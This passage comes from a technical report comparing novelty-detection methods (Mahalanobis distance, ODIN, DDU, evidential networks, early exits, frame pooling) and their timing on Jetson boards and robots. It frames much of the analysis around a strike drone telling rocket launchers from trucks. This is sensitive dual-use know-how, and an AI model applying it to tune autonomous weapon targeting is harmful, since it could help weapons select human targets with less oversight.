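| Last features only | 45.5% |
| Last features, with pixel shift | 7.7% |
| Several layers, no pixel shift | 8.6% |
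| Several layers, with pixel shift | 3.6% |

The third version is the most useful for a drone because it needs only one forward pass and has most of the benefit of the shift. For ResNet-18, storing covariance matrices for layers with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels would take 1.4 MB, only a third more than the last layer alone. However, each layer must be given a weight, and Lee and colleagues set the weights by training a small classifier on validation samples. They report that familiar images and artificially altered versions of them can replace real novel examples, which a weapon's designers may not have.

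*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that the shift did not always improve detection, and that the result depended on the network and the images.

ODIN has a second ingredient, temperature, which needs no backward pass. The software divides all logits by a large number T before applying softmax. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) cites later studies that attribute ODIN's success mainly to this step, because it makes the score behave more like a logit. For large T, the highest confidence is approximately:

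(1/K) × [1 + (maximum logit − average logit) / T]

where K is the number of classes. But the gap between the maximum and average logit is 5 for both the truck (8, 1, 0) and the launcher (4, −3, −4). Temperature alone would therefore not separate them, while the maximum logit would.

The next table compares the costs for ResNet-18 with ten classes.

| Score | Stored data | Added MACs | Share of the classifier's arithmetic |
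|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, maximum logit or energy | none | almost none | about 0% |
| ReAct with energy | one number | 5,120 | 0.001% |
| ViM | 0.5 MB | 130,000 | 0.02% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 1.1 MB | 270,000 | 0.05% |
| Nearest neighbours, 500 vectors | 1 MB | 260,000 | 0.05% |
| Nearest neighbours, 50,000 vectors | 102 MB | 26 million | 5% |
| ODIN | none | 1.7 billion | 300% |

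### Scoring objects instead of whole images

These compute figures are for a classifier that gives each image one label. The Swedish strike drone runs YOLOv8 Nano, which can find several vehicles in one frame, so a novelty detector would have to score each box separately. With features of the same size, scoring ten boxes would take 2.7 million MACs with Mahalanobis distance and 256 million with a full nearest-neighbour search.

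YOLOv8 also scores each class independently instead of using softmax, so its class scores need not add up to 100%. The maximum logit suits independent scores like these. On MS-COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes with several objects in each, Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying softmax to the outputs lowered the AUROC by 19.6 percentage points compared with using the maximum logit.

When the object detector misses a vehicle, it draws no box, so the vehicle gets no novelty score. Scoring every pixel avoids this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this approach on driving scenes with a network that labels each pixel, and the maximum logit worked better than the other scores they tried. In one of their collections, unfamiliar objects covered an average of only 0.83% of the image, so a single score for the whole frame could easily have missed them. Labeling every pixel usually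 takes more computation than drawing boxes, which may rule it out on a small drone.

### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives novel inputs the same features as familiar ones. Training encourages this because a classifier only has to tell its known classes apart. If wheels and a long cab are enough to distinguish trucks from tanks and cars, the network can ignore everything behind the cab. It then gives a rocket launcher the same features as a truck, so Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, ViM and ReAct all rate the launcher as familiar. Detectors that use only the logits do too, because the last layer calculates the logits from the same features.

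One way to limit collapse is to require that different images keep different features:

K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h₁, h₂) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit stops different images from having the same features. The upper limit keeps small changes, such as sensor noise, from moving the features too far. A function that meets both limits is bi-Lipschitz.

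Engineers can use residual connections and spectral normalization to approximately preserve the distances between inputs as they pass through a network. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes h + g(h). Spectral normalization divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input. If this keeps g from stretching any distance by more than a factor c, where c is less than 1, the distance between two of the block's outputs is between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times the distance between their inputs.

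This guarantee weakens with depth. If c is 0.5, one block preserves at least half the distance between two images, but eight blocks may preserve only 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of it. Layers that shrink the image can reduce the distance further. According to *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), an extra layer that reduces the number of features raises the risk of collapse, and batch normalization, a common rescaling step, can stretch distances unless engineers constrain it too.

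A more basic problem is that the limits concern pixel distances between images rather than differences in meaning. Two photographs of the same truck, in sunlight and in shade, may differ in most of their pixels, while a truck and a launcher on the same chassis may differ only in a small area behind the cab. Keeping feature distances in proportion to pixel distances could therefore place the launcher closer than some other trucks to a familiar one.

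### Networks trained for single-pass detection

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) adds spectral normalization to a network with residual connections. After training, engineers fit a separate bell curve to the features of each class. The novelty score is the negative logarithm of their combined density:

S(x) = −log(sum over classes of π_c × N(h; μ_c, Σ_c))

where π_c is the share of training images in class c and N is the density of its bell curve. *probly* (2026) also lists a second output from the same pass, the entropy of the softmax percentages, which indicates ambiguity. A familiar truck in thick dust might have a normal density but high entropy, while a launcher should have a low density.

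DDU stores a covariance matrix for every class. With 512 features and ten classes, the matrices take up 10.5 MB and using them takes 2.6 million MACs, or 0.5% of the classifier's arithmetic. A network with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features would need about 17 GB, far more than most onboard computers have. Sharing one matrix between classes would reduce this to 17 MB, but would require assuming that every class has the same spread.

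*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared DDU with an ensemble of five networks, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. On house numbers, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979 and the ensemble 0.977. On CIFAR-100, a near-OOD test, DDU scored 0.913 and the ensemble 0.921. DDU therefore came close to the ensemble with about a fifth of the arithmetic, but ordinary softmax entropy scored 0.894 on the near-OOD test.

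Mukhoti and colleagues found that the design of the network also mattered. In a test of telling digits from pictures of clothing, the densities of familiar and novel images overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections, but separated in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization. Very small computers often run simple networks like LeNet, so this method may work poorly on them.

DUQ, a forerunner of DDU, replaces softmax with a measure of how close an image is to a central point, or centroid, for each class:

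K_c = exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

S(x) = 1 − max K_c

Here e_c is the centroid, n is the number of values in it, W_c is a matrix for class c, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced the method. With centroids of 512 values, the size *probly* uses, ten classes need about 10.5 MB and 2.6 million MACs, the same as DDU.

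DUQ's extra computation is mainly in training. It limits feature collapse with a gradient penalty, which requires additional differentiation at every training step and is slower and less stable than spectral normalization. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes failed attempts to train DUQ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with ResNet-50, attributes the failures to the gradient penalty, and reports more success after replacing it with spectral normalization.

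DUQ also doesn't reliably distinguish ambiguous objects from novel ones. A dusty vehicle that looks halfway between a truck and a tank is some distance from both centroids, so DUQ can give it the same score as a launcher. Like DDU, DUQ misses a launcher whose features are close to those of a familiar truck.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence e_k for each class instead of a logit. Its total evidence determines its uncertainty u:

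S = sum over classes of (e_k + 1)

probability of class k = (e_k + 1) / S

u = K / S

Suppose there are three classes. Evidence of 72 for truck and none for the others gives S = 75, a probability of 97% for truck and an uncertainty of 4%. If the evidence is split evenly between truck and tank, each has a probability of 49%, but the uncertainty is still 4%. With no evidence, each class has a probability of 33% and the uncertainty is 100%. In principle, the network can therefore distinguish a picture that fits two classes from one that fits none.

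The calculation needs no stored data and only a few additions and divisions. Khot, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification*, used it to classify sprays of particles from proton collisions. They liked that it takes little computation, because particle detectors use small, fast chips to decide which collisions to record. Drones also have to make quick decisions on limited hardware.

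Engineers have to train the network with a special loss function that rewards correct predictions and penalises evidence for wrong classes. An annealing coefficient sets the strength of that penalty, so the reported uncertainty depends partly on this training setting. Khot and colleagues had to adjust the coefficient because the usual setting did not always work best. A penalty that is too strong too early in training can push the network towards equal probabilities for every class.

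Another objection is that the evidence does not measure how much data the network was trained on. If engineers doubled the training set by adding more pictures of the same kinds, the average loss would have much the same minimum. The network would therefore learn to output much the same evidence, even though uncertainty due to lack of data should fall.

The training also gives no guarantee about images unlike those in the training set. A launcher with strong truck features can produce 72 units of truck evidence and an uncertainty of 4%, just as a truck does. Khot and colleagues report several pitfalls in using the uncertainty to detect unfamiliar particles. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) tries to correct the method's limitations by adding spectral normalization and a density of the features. These additions make the method more like DDU and require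 some of the storage that a plain evidential network avoids.

### Stopping at an early layer

A detector can sometimes flag an image before the network finishes its forward pass. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) found that the output of one early layer could separate familiar from novel image collections well. If that output is ready a quarter of the way through a 20-millisecond forward pass, the software could flag a frame after about 5 milliseconds and skip the rest of the pass.

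The best layer to use depends on the kind of novelty. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, so a detector can use them to recognise a grey digit among colour photographs, or perhaps a frame from a failing sensor. A launcher has much the same edges and textures as a truck, so telling them apart depends on the later layers, which combine those features into whole objects. When Sun and colleagues tested ReAct, they found less difference between familiar and novel images in early layers than in the second-to-last layer.

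Lin, Dutta Roy and Li made the stopping point depend on the image. Their detector, which they describe in *MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021), uses a network with five exits, each with its own small classifier. It compresses each image with a method such as PNG and divides the size L by the largest size L_max among familiar images:

exit = 5 × L / L_max, rounded up, with a maximum of 5

An image with a ratio of 0.35 leaves at the second exit, since 5 × 0.35 = 1.75. The detector then calculates the energy score from that exit's logits. Energy scores from different exits are not directly comparable, so the software subtracts the average score for familiar images at the same exit. This requires storing only five numbers and lets one threshold work for all exits.

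Across ten collections of novel images, the early exits reduced computation by 22% on average and by 71% on the simplest images. Novelty detection was slightly better than when every image went to the last exit, and accuracy on familiar images barely changed.

The saving would probably be smaller on a drone. Images of a launcher and a truck in the same cluttered landscape compress about equally poorly, so both would go to a late exit. Designers also have to allow enough time for a frame that uses every layer. Lin and colleagues call the compression time negligible, but they used images of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than a camera frame.

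*Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) instead tries to detect each novel image at the layer that suits it best, arguing that later layers can "overthink" simple novel images. *When Less Compute Is More* (2026) supports this idea with three pretrained outlier detectors of 10 or 12 layers. Stopping each detector at the best layer for each dataset improved average performance by 4.7% to 7.3% on real data. But the researchers chose those layers with hindsight, which a drone's designers could not do for vehicles they had not anticipated.

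### Single-pass methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods use information that earlier scores discard. The maximum logit score, for example, uses only the network's highest logit. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues at Panasonic's automotive company (2025) combine that logit with other high ones, choosing how many to use for each network. They report that this lowered the FPR95 on ImageNet by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone. The method adds almost no computation because the network has already calculated all the logits.

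*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the same criticism of the maximum logit and describes softmax with a temperature as generally better. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, found the maximum logit better than ordinary softmax, so designers would need to test both methods on their own network.

*Catalyst* (2026) uses information that a network loses when it averages its activations into features. ResNet-18's last convolutional layer produces a 4 by 4 map for each of 512 channels, and the network averages each map into a single feature. A map with 0.5 in all 16 places has the same average as one with a single 8 and 15 zeros. *Catalyst* could distinguish the two because it uses statistics from the maps themselves. This means processing 8,192 numbers instead of 512, which adds very little computation. The paper reports consistently better results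 than recent competing methods. *DAVIS* (2026) similarly uses the strongest activations and their variance.

These statistics could help if averaging had hidden the launch tubes, but not if the earlier layers had not encoded them. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as a central obstacle to single-pass detection.

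Reported improvements can also be inflated. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one such gain to signs of which collection an image came from. Collections can differ in compression, cropping or camera as well as in what they show. A detector tested on tank photographs from one source and launcher photographs from another might learn to tell the sources apart, then fail when the same drone camera films both vehicles.

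The monitored network's training can also change the results, as contrastive training did for nearest neighbours. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines how training strategies affect detectors that engineers add afterwards. The developers of the Swedish drone retrain its network on data from the field, which would change the features and logits each time. They would have to recalculate any stored averages, covariance matrices or feature vectors, reset the threshold, and retest the detector before each update.

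## Timing tests on embedded graphics boards and robots

Operation counts predict running time well for some novelty detectors but badly for others. On a Jetson Nano, a small embedded GPU module, ODIN took 4.3 times as long as the network alone, close to the factor of four expected from its extra passes. A nearest-neighbour search more than doubled the time, though it adds about 5% to the arithmetic. On working robots, competition from other software could delay a result by far more than the detector's own running time.

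### Thirteen detectors on a Jetson Nano

Luan and colleagues timed 13 detectors that engineers can add to a trained network, using a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory and a workstation with a desktop graphics card. They ran the detectors on each machine once with the graphics processor (GPU) and once with only the main processor (CPU). The more demanding of their two tests used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the monitored network.

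The table shows the total time of the steps in each of six detectors on the Jetson Nano. Three of these detectors have not appeared earlier in this report. KL-Matching compares the softmax percentages with a typical pattern for each class. OpenMax uses distances to class averages to estimate the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients.

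| Detector | Forward passes, GPU | Other steps, GPU | Total, GPU | Total, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-Matching | 5.9 ms | 0.9 ms | 6.8 ms | 53 ms |
| OpenMax | 5.5 ms | 2.0 ms | 7.5 ms | 56 ms |
| GradNorm | 5.9 ms | 2.8 ms | 8.7 ms | 52 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.9 ms | 7.5 ms | 13.4 ms | 65 ms |
| ODIN | 11.8 ms | 13.3 ms | 25.1 ms | 307 ms |
| Mahalanobis, three layers with pixel shift | 35.8 ms | 10.1 ms | 45.9 ms | 473 ms |

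Six other detectors, including softmax confidence, maximum logit, energy, ViM and ReAct, were so quick that Luan and colleagues did not break down their times.

The pixel shift takes up most of the Mahalanobis method's running time. Calculating the distances for all three layers takes only about 0.7 milliseconds. Without the shift, the detector would need one forward pass and one set of distances, which would take about 6.6 milliseconds instead of 46. The software also seems to run a separate first pass for each layer, since that step takes 17.7 milliseconds, three times as long as a single pass. Using one pass for all three layers could save about 12 milliseconds, even if the shift were kept.

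The nearest-neighbour search gained little from the GPU, taking 9.0 milliseconds on the CPU and 7.5 on the GPU, while the network sped up ninefold. GradNorm's own step slowed from 1.2 to 2.8 milliseconds when the network moved to the GPU, because the software had to switch between the two processors.

ODIN adds proportionally more processing time on a board without a usable GPU. Its backward pass took 196 milliseconds on the CPU, nearly four times as long as a forward pass, whereas on the GPU it took just over twice as long as a forward pass.

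A thirteenth detector, Gram, records how strongly the channels in each layer vary together and flags values outside the range seen in training. It worked on the Jetson Nano with LeNet but ran out of memory with ResNet-18, a much larger network. On the workstation's GPU it took 1.7 milliseconds, 11 times as long as the network alone.

Slower detectors were not reliably more accurate. When handwritten digits were the familiar images, Gram had the highest AUROC on far-OOD images and the lowest on near-OOD ones. The Mahalanobis method did best on near-OOD images in that test, but was only average on them when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set. Luan and colleagues describe softmax confidence, maximum logit, energy, ViM and ReAct as safe choices for most uses, because all five ran quickly and had relatively high AUROC. A slower detector is therefore worth using on a drone only if a test on the drone's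 own images shows a benefit.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Luan and colleagues report the average time per image in a batch, not latency. At 5.9 milliseconds per image, one batch of 32 took about 189 milliseconds, so the delay for a single image could be anywhere between those two figures. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) describes a Jetson Nano test that ran a compressed detector on one image at a time, which is closer to how a drone would use it.

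The images were only 32 pixels wide. A larger image makes every forward and backward pass slower, so ODIN should still take about four times as long as the network alone. The nearest-neighbour search compares feature vectors whose length doesn't depend on image size, so it would add a smaller percentage to the time for a full camera frame.

All the code was in Python, which is much slower than compiled code. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) gives an idea of the difference on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a faster version of the Orin Nano. A fruit-detection network took 29 milliseconds per image in PyTorch, a Python framework. Converting it with TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for preparing networks to run on its chips, cut this to 12 milliseconds, and using 16-bit numbers cut it to 6. The energy used per image, excluding what the module draws when idle, fell by about two-thirds.

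Speeding up only the network increases the detector's share of the running time. If a Python detector adds 2 milliseconds to a 29-millisecond network, it takes 6% of the total time. If the network's time then drops to 6 milliseconds and the detector's does not change, the detector's share rises to 25%. Luan and colleagues saw the same effect with LeNet, where some detectors took nearly all the running time on a GPU. They point out that engineers would have to convert the scoring code as well as the network.

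The benchmark also leaves out ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and generative models. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) fills part of this gap with timings from a text-classification task on a server's graphics card. For each portion of the test data, softmax scores took 1.6 seconds, Mahalanobis distance took 5.8 seconds, and dropout with 20 passes took 21.1 seconds. Dropout took only about 13 times as long as softmax despite its 20 passes, perhaps because some of the softmax time was fixed overhead. A Jetson has much less spare capacity than a server card, so the ratio there could be closer to 20.

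### Measurements on Orin modules

The Jetson Nano dates from 2019, and the modules investigators have found in Russian drones belong to the newer Orin family. No published benchmark seems to repeat Luan and colleagues' broad comparison on an Orin module, but narrower tests give some idea of the computing demands.

*UfM* (2026) measured how much time, energy and memory uncertainty estimates take on a Jetson AGX Orin, using networks that estimate the distance to each part of a room. With an ensemble of ten, the uncertainty estimate took about 90% of the total time, energy and memory, as expected, since nine of the ten networks are there only for that estimate. A newer GPU shortens each pass but doesn't change that ratio.

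A faster module may also have no time left for novelty detection if it runs a larger network. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) used a Jetson Orin NX to estimate a drone's position and orientation from a single camera. Even after conversion with TensorRT, the network took 0.18 seconds per image, or 5.5 images a second, with the whole module dedicated to it. A novelty detector that needed a second forward pass would roughly halve that rate.

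Running several copies of the network on staggered frames produced more estimates per second, but each estimate was older when it arrived, partly because the copies slowed one another down. Running ensemble members side by side on a busy GPU could have the same trade-off. The researchers also tested the drone with the network's delay set to 0.4 seconds, more than twice the normal delay, because a Jetson's speed depends on the surrounding temperature.

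### Comparing drone methods at equal cost

Comparing one network with an ensemble of five is a poor guide for a drone that has time to run only one network. Jia, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aligned Epistemic Uncertainty for Onboard UAV Trajectory Prediction*, propose comparing methods by number of forward passes, amount of arithmetic, and running time on a CPU that stands in for the onboard computer. They applied this to networks that predict a drone's path and limited their own method to a single forward pass.

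That method adapts DDU, the feature-density detector, from classifiers to path predictors, whose numerical outputs need error margins. Jia and colleagues trained the network with spectral normalization, fitted a mixture of bell curves to its features, and used isotonic calibration to turn each density into a variance. Isotonic calibration fits a curve that can only rise or only fall, so a less familiar input never gets a smaller error margin than a more familiar one.

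The additional steps lengthened the running time by about 8.5%, and the method ran about 4.6 times as fast as an ensemble of five, which matches 5 / 1.085. In a simulated scenario with violent manoeuvres and long outages, the adapted DDU had a survival probability of 0.92, compared with 0.45 for the ensemble. Survival is measured over a whole outage, so one bad prediction can count against an otherwise accurate path.

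This is the most direct evidence that a single-pass method can suit a drone, but it comes from a simulation and a stand-in processor. Part of the difference in survival may come from the calibration step, which designers could also apply to an ensemble. A path predictor takes in a short series of measurements, so the result is weak evidence on whether DDU would recognise an unfamiliar vehicle in a camera frame.

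### A robot that has to stop in time

Duckietown is a miniature town in which researchers test self-driving software on small wheeled robots. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested whether a novelty detector could stop one of these robots before it hit an obstacle. The robot's Raspberry Pi 3B+ ran the detector alongside lane-following software. The detector was a VAE that scored only the latent code. Its training images showed clear lanes, so any obstacle in the lane counted as novel.

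The robot started 70 centimetres from the obstacle and stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs, at a median distance of 14.5 centimetres. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from 74% to 95%.

The detector was too slow to prevent the five collisions. In each one, it gave at least one image a score above the threshold, but finished calculating that score only after the robot had hit the obstacle. The detector's median running time was about 0.54 seconds. The camera took 16 frames in that time, and the software skipped all but the latest. The last two checks before each collision were slower than the median, taking between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds each. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 11 metres during a median check and 27 metres during the slowest one.

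Passing images and commands between programs took very little time. Yuhas and colleagues suspect that the slow runs were caused by the operating system, which did not guarantee when each program would run. Their test therefore supports limiting a detector's slowest run times as well as its average.

The threshold makes the success rate look better than it might be in practice. The researchers set it so that 20% of familiar images would exceed it, instead of the usual 5%. At one check every 0.54 seconds, this would cause a false stop about every 2.7 seconds. Some of the successful stops may have been false alarms that happened to come at the right time, and two robots halted more than 60 centimetres from the obstacle. Lowering the threshold further would prevent more collisions but cause more unnecessary stops.

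Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, moved the test to a Jetson Nano and added a network that finds objects. They also changed the operating system to give urgent tasks more predictable timing. Their detector looked for unfamiliar movement between frames, and they dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow. Running alone, the detector averaged 53 milliseconds. With all three tasks running, its results always arrived within 800 milliseconds, in time to stop the robot.

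The object-finding network slowed down the most, from 163 milliseconds on its own to much longer alongside the other two tasks. The lane follower still met its deadlines. Yuhas and Easwaran think the three tasks filled the board's 2 GB of memory, which forced the system to keep moving data to and from slower storage. A novelty detector can therefore slow down the network it is meant to protect, and testing each program separately would not reveal the problem.

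### Shrinking the image before the detector sees it

Engineers can save time in how they prepare an image for the detector. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a genetic algorithm to search for the best image size, colour setting and resizing method. The algorithm tests a group of settings, combines and randomly alters the best ones, and repeats this many times.

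The VAE detector originally used colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the best small version used greyscale images of 29 by 29 pixels. The method cut the detector's response time by 37.5%, but its combined AUROC for rain and unusual brightness fell by 3.5%, from 0.831 to 0.802. For a movement-based detector, the method cut response time by 51.2% and AUROC by 0.7%.

The search requires examples of the novelty that the detector should catch, and settings that work for one kind of novelty can fail for another. With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, the VAE had an AUROC of 0.82 for unusual brightness but 0.50 for rain, which is no better than chance. Designers could use the search to tune a drone's detector for fog or darkness, but not for vehicles they haven't anticipated.

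The researchers also split the detector into several programs that could work on successive frames at the same time. The split delayed each result and did not increase the number of frames processed per second, probably because the programs kept waiting for data to move in and out of memory.

### Correct answers that arrive late

In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) tested how other software affects the timing of a neural network, MobileNetV2, on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. The deadline was 100 milliseconds per image. One version of the network ran on the GPU and another on the CPU. Swami then kept the CPU busy with artificial work and, in the hardest test, also filled half the memory, wrote to disk and ran four Bluetooth connections.

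| Competing load | GPU, average | CPU, average | CPU, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU 25% busy | 10.6 ms | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU 75% busy | 10.6 ms | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| Combined load | 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The 99th percentile is the time that only one run in a hundred exceeds. The 25% load is a clearer warning than the combined load, which Swami emphasises, because at least one run in a hundred was late even though the average time was a third of the deadline.

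The answers stayed correct throughout, so both versions would have passed an accuracy test. Swami compared the softmax percentages with those from an idle computer, and none differed by more than 2.5 percentage points in 107,500 runs.

A later article, *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (Swami, 2026), attributes the GPU version's steady timing mainly to the GPU's separate route to memory. The original paper is more cautious, because the two versions also differed in software, numerical precision and the points where timing started and ended. Swami did not vary these factors one at a time, so the original paper's caution is better supported.

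The GPU version also kept its timing when up to four other networks shared the GPU, but this may not hold on a busier drone. MobileNetV2 needed the GPU for only about 11 of every 100 milliseconds, so the networks could easily take turns. In the pose-estimation test on the Orin NX, where one network took 0.18 seconds per image, additional copies slowed one another down.

Swami tested a classifier without a novelty detector, but the result matters for any detector whose score runs on the CPU. Luan and colleagues' software always ran KL-Matching on the CPU, even when the network used the GPU. If a drone's CPU is busy, the label "truck" could arrive on time but the novelty score could arrive too late to affect the decision. Designers can prevent this by moving the score to the GPU, or by making the software wait for the score before acting on the label. Waiting is safer, but the drone can then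 react only as fast as its slowest program allows.

### Pooling evidence over frames

A camera films the same vehicle many times, so a detector can combine several weak signs of novelty. Cai and Koutsoukos first convert each frame's score into a p-value, the share of familiar test images that scored at least as high. A p-value of 0.01 means that only 1% of familiar images looked as strange. They then combine the p-values of the last N frames:

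M = average over ε from 0 to 1 of [product over the N frames of ε × p^(ε − 1)]

If ε is 0.5, each frame contributes a factor of 0.5/√p. A strange frame with a p-value of 0.01 contributes 5, and an ordinary one with a p-value of 0.5 contributes 0.71. Three of these strange frames in a row give a product of 125, while one between two ordinary frames gives 2.5. Engineers can avoid choosing a value of ε by averaging over all of them. The software raises an alarm when M, or more often its logarithm, passes a threshold.

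Cai and Koutsoukos tested novelty detectors on a simulated car that brakes for a stationary vehicle while rain grows heavier. Their fastest detector, deep SVDD, is a network that maps familiar images close to a central point and scores each new image by its distance from that point. With a window of 20 frames, it raised no false alarms in 108 ordinary episodes and caught all 92 with unfamiliar rain. On average, the alarm came 13.3 frames after the rain exceeded the training range, or 0.66 seconds at 20 frames a second. A car travelling at 27 metres a second covers 18 metres in that time.

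These error rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same 200 episodes. The delay could be shorter for a vehicle that appears suddenly, since the rain was only slightly unfamiliar at first.

Deep SVDD took about 2.3 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, and the braking system's own network took 3.9. A VAE detector that pooled 10 reconstructions of each frame took 31 milliseconds. With 20 reconstructions it took 65, which exceeds the 50 milliseconds between frames. The paper's claim that detection takes about as long as the monitored network holds for deep SVDD but not for the VAE. A nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels took about 2 seconds.

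The benefit of pooling depends on how much new information each frame adds. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar frames and the software raises an alarm only after three flags in a row. If the flags were independent, three consecutive familiar frames would cause a false alarm with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if 80% of false flags are followed by another, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 1 in 31. Cai and Koutsoukos measured how long successive scores stayed correlated and chose a window longer than that, which was about 9 frames in the braking test. Pooling does not help detect a rocket launcher that looks like an ordinary truck in every frame.

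An ensemble can use the same idea to avoid running all its members on every image. *UfM* describes a version that alternates between members from frame to frame and combines their estimates for the same points in the room. This saves most of the time and energy, but all the members still have to stay in memory. A drone could similarly track a vehicle and show each new view of it to a different member, but the members might then disagree because the view had changed rather than because the vehicle was novel.

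### Running a costly detector only when needed

Software can also save time by running a slow detector on only some frames. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second with a camera that takes 30 frames a second. Its network takes 20 milliseconds per frame, an energy score adds almost no time, and ODIN adds 60 milliseconds.

ODIN can run at most once every five frames. Five ordinary passes and one ODIN check take 5 × 20 + 60 = 160 milliseconds, just under the 167 milliseconds the camera takes to deliver five frames. The table compares this schedule with two others. The last column gives the delay between the first frame that shows a launcher and ODIN's result.

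| When ODIN runs | Average time per frame | Longest time for one frame | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every frame the software processes | 80 ms | 80 ms | 80–160 ms |
| On every fifth frame | 32 ms | 80 ms | 80–213 ms |
| When the energy score is ambiguous (10% of frames) | 26 ms | 80 ms | 80 ms, or no check at all |

The first schedule detects the launcher fairly quickly, but the network can label only 12.5 frames a second instead of 30. Checking every fifth frame lets the network label all 30 frames each second. In the worst case, the launcher appears just after a checked frame, the software waits four frames for the next check, and the drone covers 6.4 metres before the result arrives. The frame after each check also has to wait for ODIN to finish, so its label arrives 67 milliseconds after the camera captures the frame, instead of the usual 20.

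Requiring three positive checks before an alarm would add two more intervals of 167 milliseconds, raising the longest delay to 547 milliseconds, or about 16 metres of flight. Pooling and skipping frames each bring some savings, but using both adds their delays together.

Using the energy score to decide when to run ODIN takes the least computation on average and usually gives the shortest delay. But if the launcher's energy score falls in the clearly familiar range, ODIN never checks it. Fog may also make nearly every frame ambiguous, which would trigger ODIN too often. The software can keep up only while ODIN runs on at most 22% of frames, since 20 + 0.22 × 60 gives an average of about 33 milliseconds per frame. A designer could limit both problems by capping the number of checks and reserving some of them for frames that look familiar.

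*Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) describes the same risk for systems in which small models pass difficult inputs to a large one. The average computation per input depends on how often they do so, and if most inputs are difficult, the system can use more computation than running the large model every time. Civilian averages are therefore a poor basis for estimating a drone's timing, because the detector runs most often in unfamiliar conditions, which is also when it matters most.

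*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) tested a two-stage design on a quadcopter. The fast first stage ran 18.8 times a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, describing the objects in view and comparing the descriptions with familiar ones. When something looked unfamiliar, a large language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, assessed whether it mattered. In one test, a keyboard on the ground triggered the first stage, and the language model correctly classified the drone as still able to land. GPT-3.5 Turbo runs in the cloud, so a drone with jammed communications would need a second stage that runs on board.

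Choosing among several detectors is harder to justify. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) used language models to pick up to three of nine detectors for each image. On microscope slides of tissue, an average of 2.6 detectors per image gave an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.787 for a weighted combination of all nine. Picking detectors at random with the same weights did just as well, at 0.766. The best single detector scored 0.799, so a designer who could identify it in advance would need only one. *SABRE* estimated each detector's reliability from a small set of labelled familiar and novel images from the place of use. Those labelled images mattered far more than the choice of detectors for each image, and a weapon's designers would find them the hardest part to obtain for unanticipated vehicles.

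## Tests on microcontrollers

A detector that needs too much computation for a drone's Jetson module gives its results late, but one that needs too much memory for a microcontroller cannot run at all. In one test, an ensemble of two small image classifiers exceeded a chip's memory by 1.9 KB, while QUTE, a design for very small computers, fitted and ran only 2% slower than a single network. Two later designs, SNAP-UQ and TCUQ, have slightly better published detection scores, but the measurements behind those scores contain serious contradictions.

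### Why memory is an absolute limit

A detector on a microcontroller has to fit its program and network weights in flash, and the intermediate results of each forward pass in working memory. A Jetson Nano can move data to slower storage when its memory fills up, but most microcontrollers cannot. A designer can sometimes add an external memory chip, but reading from it takes extra time and power.

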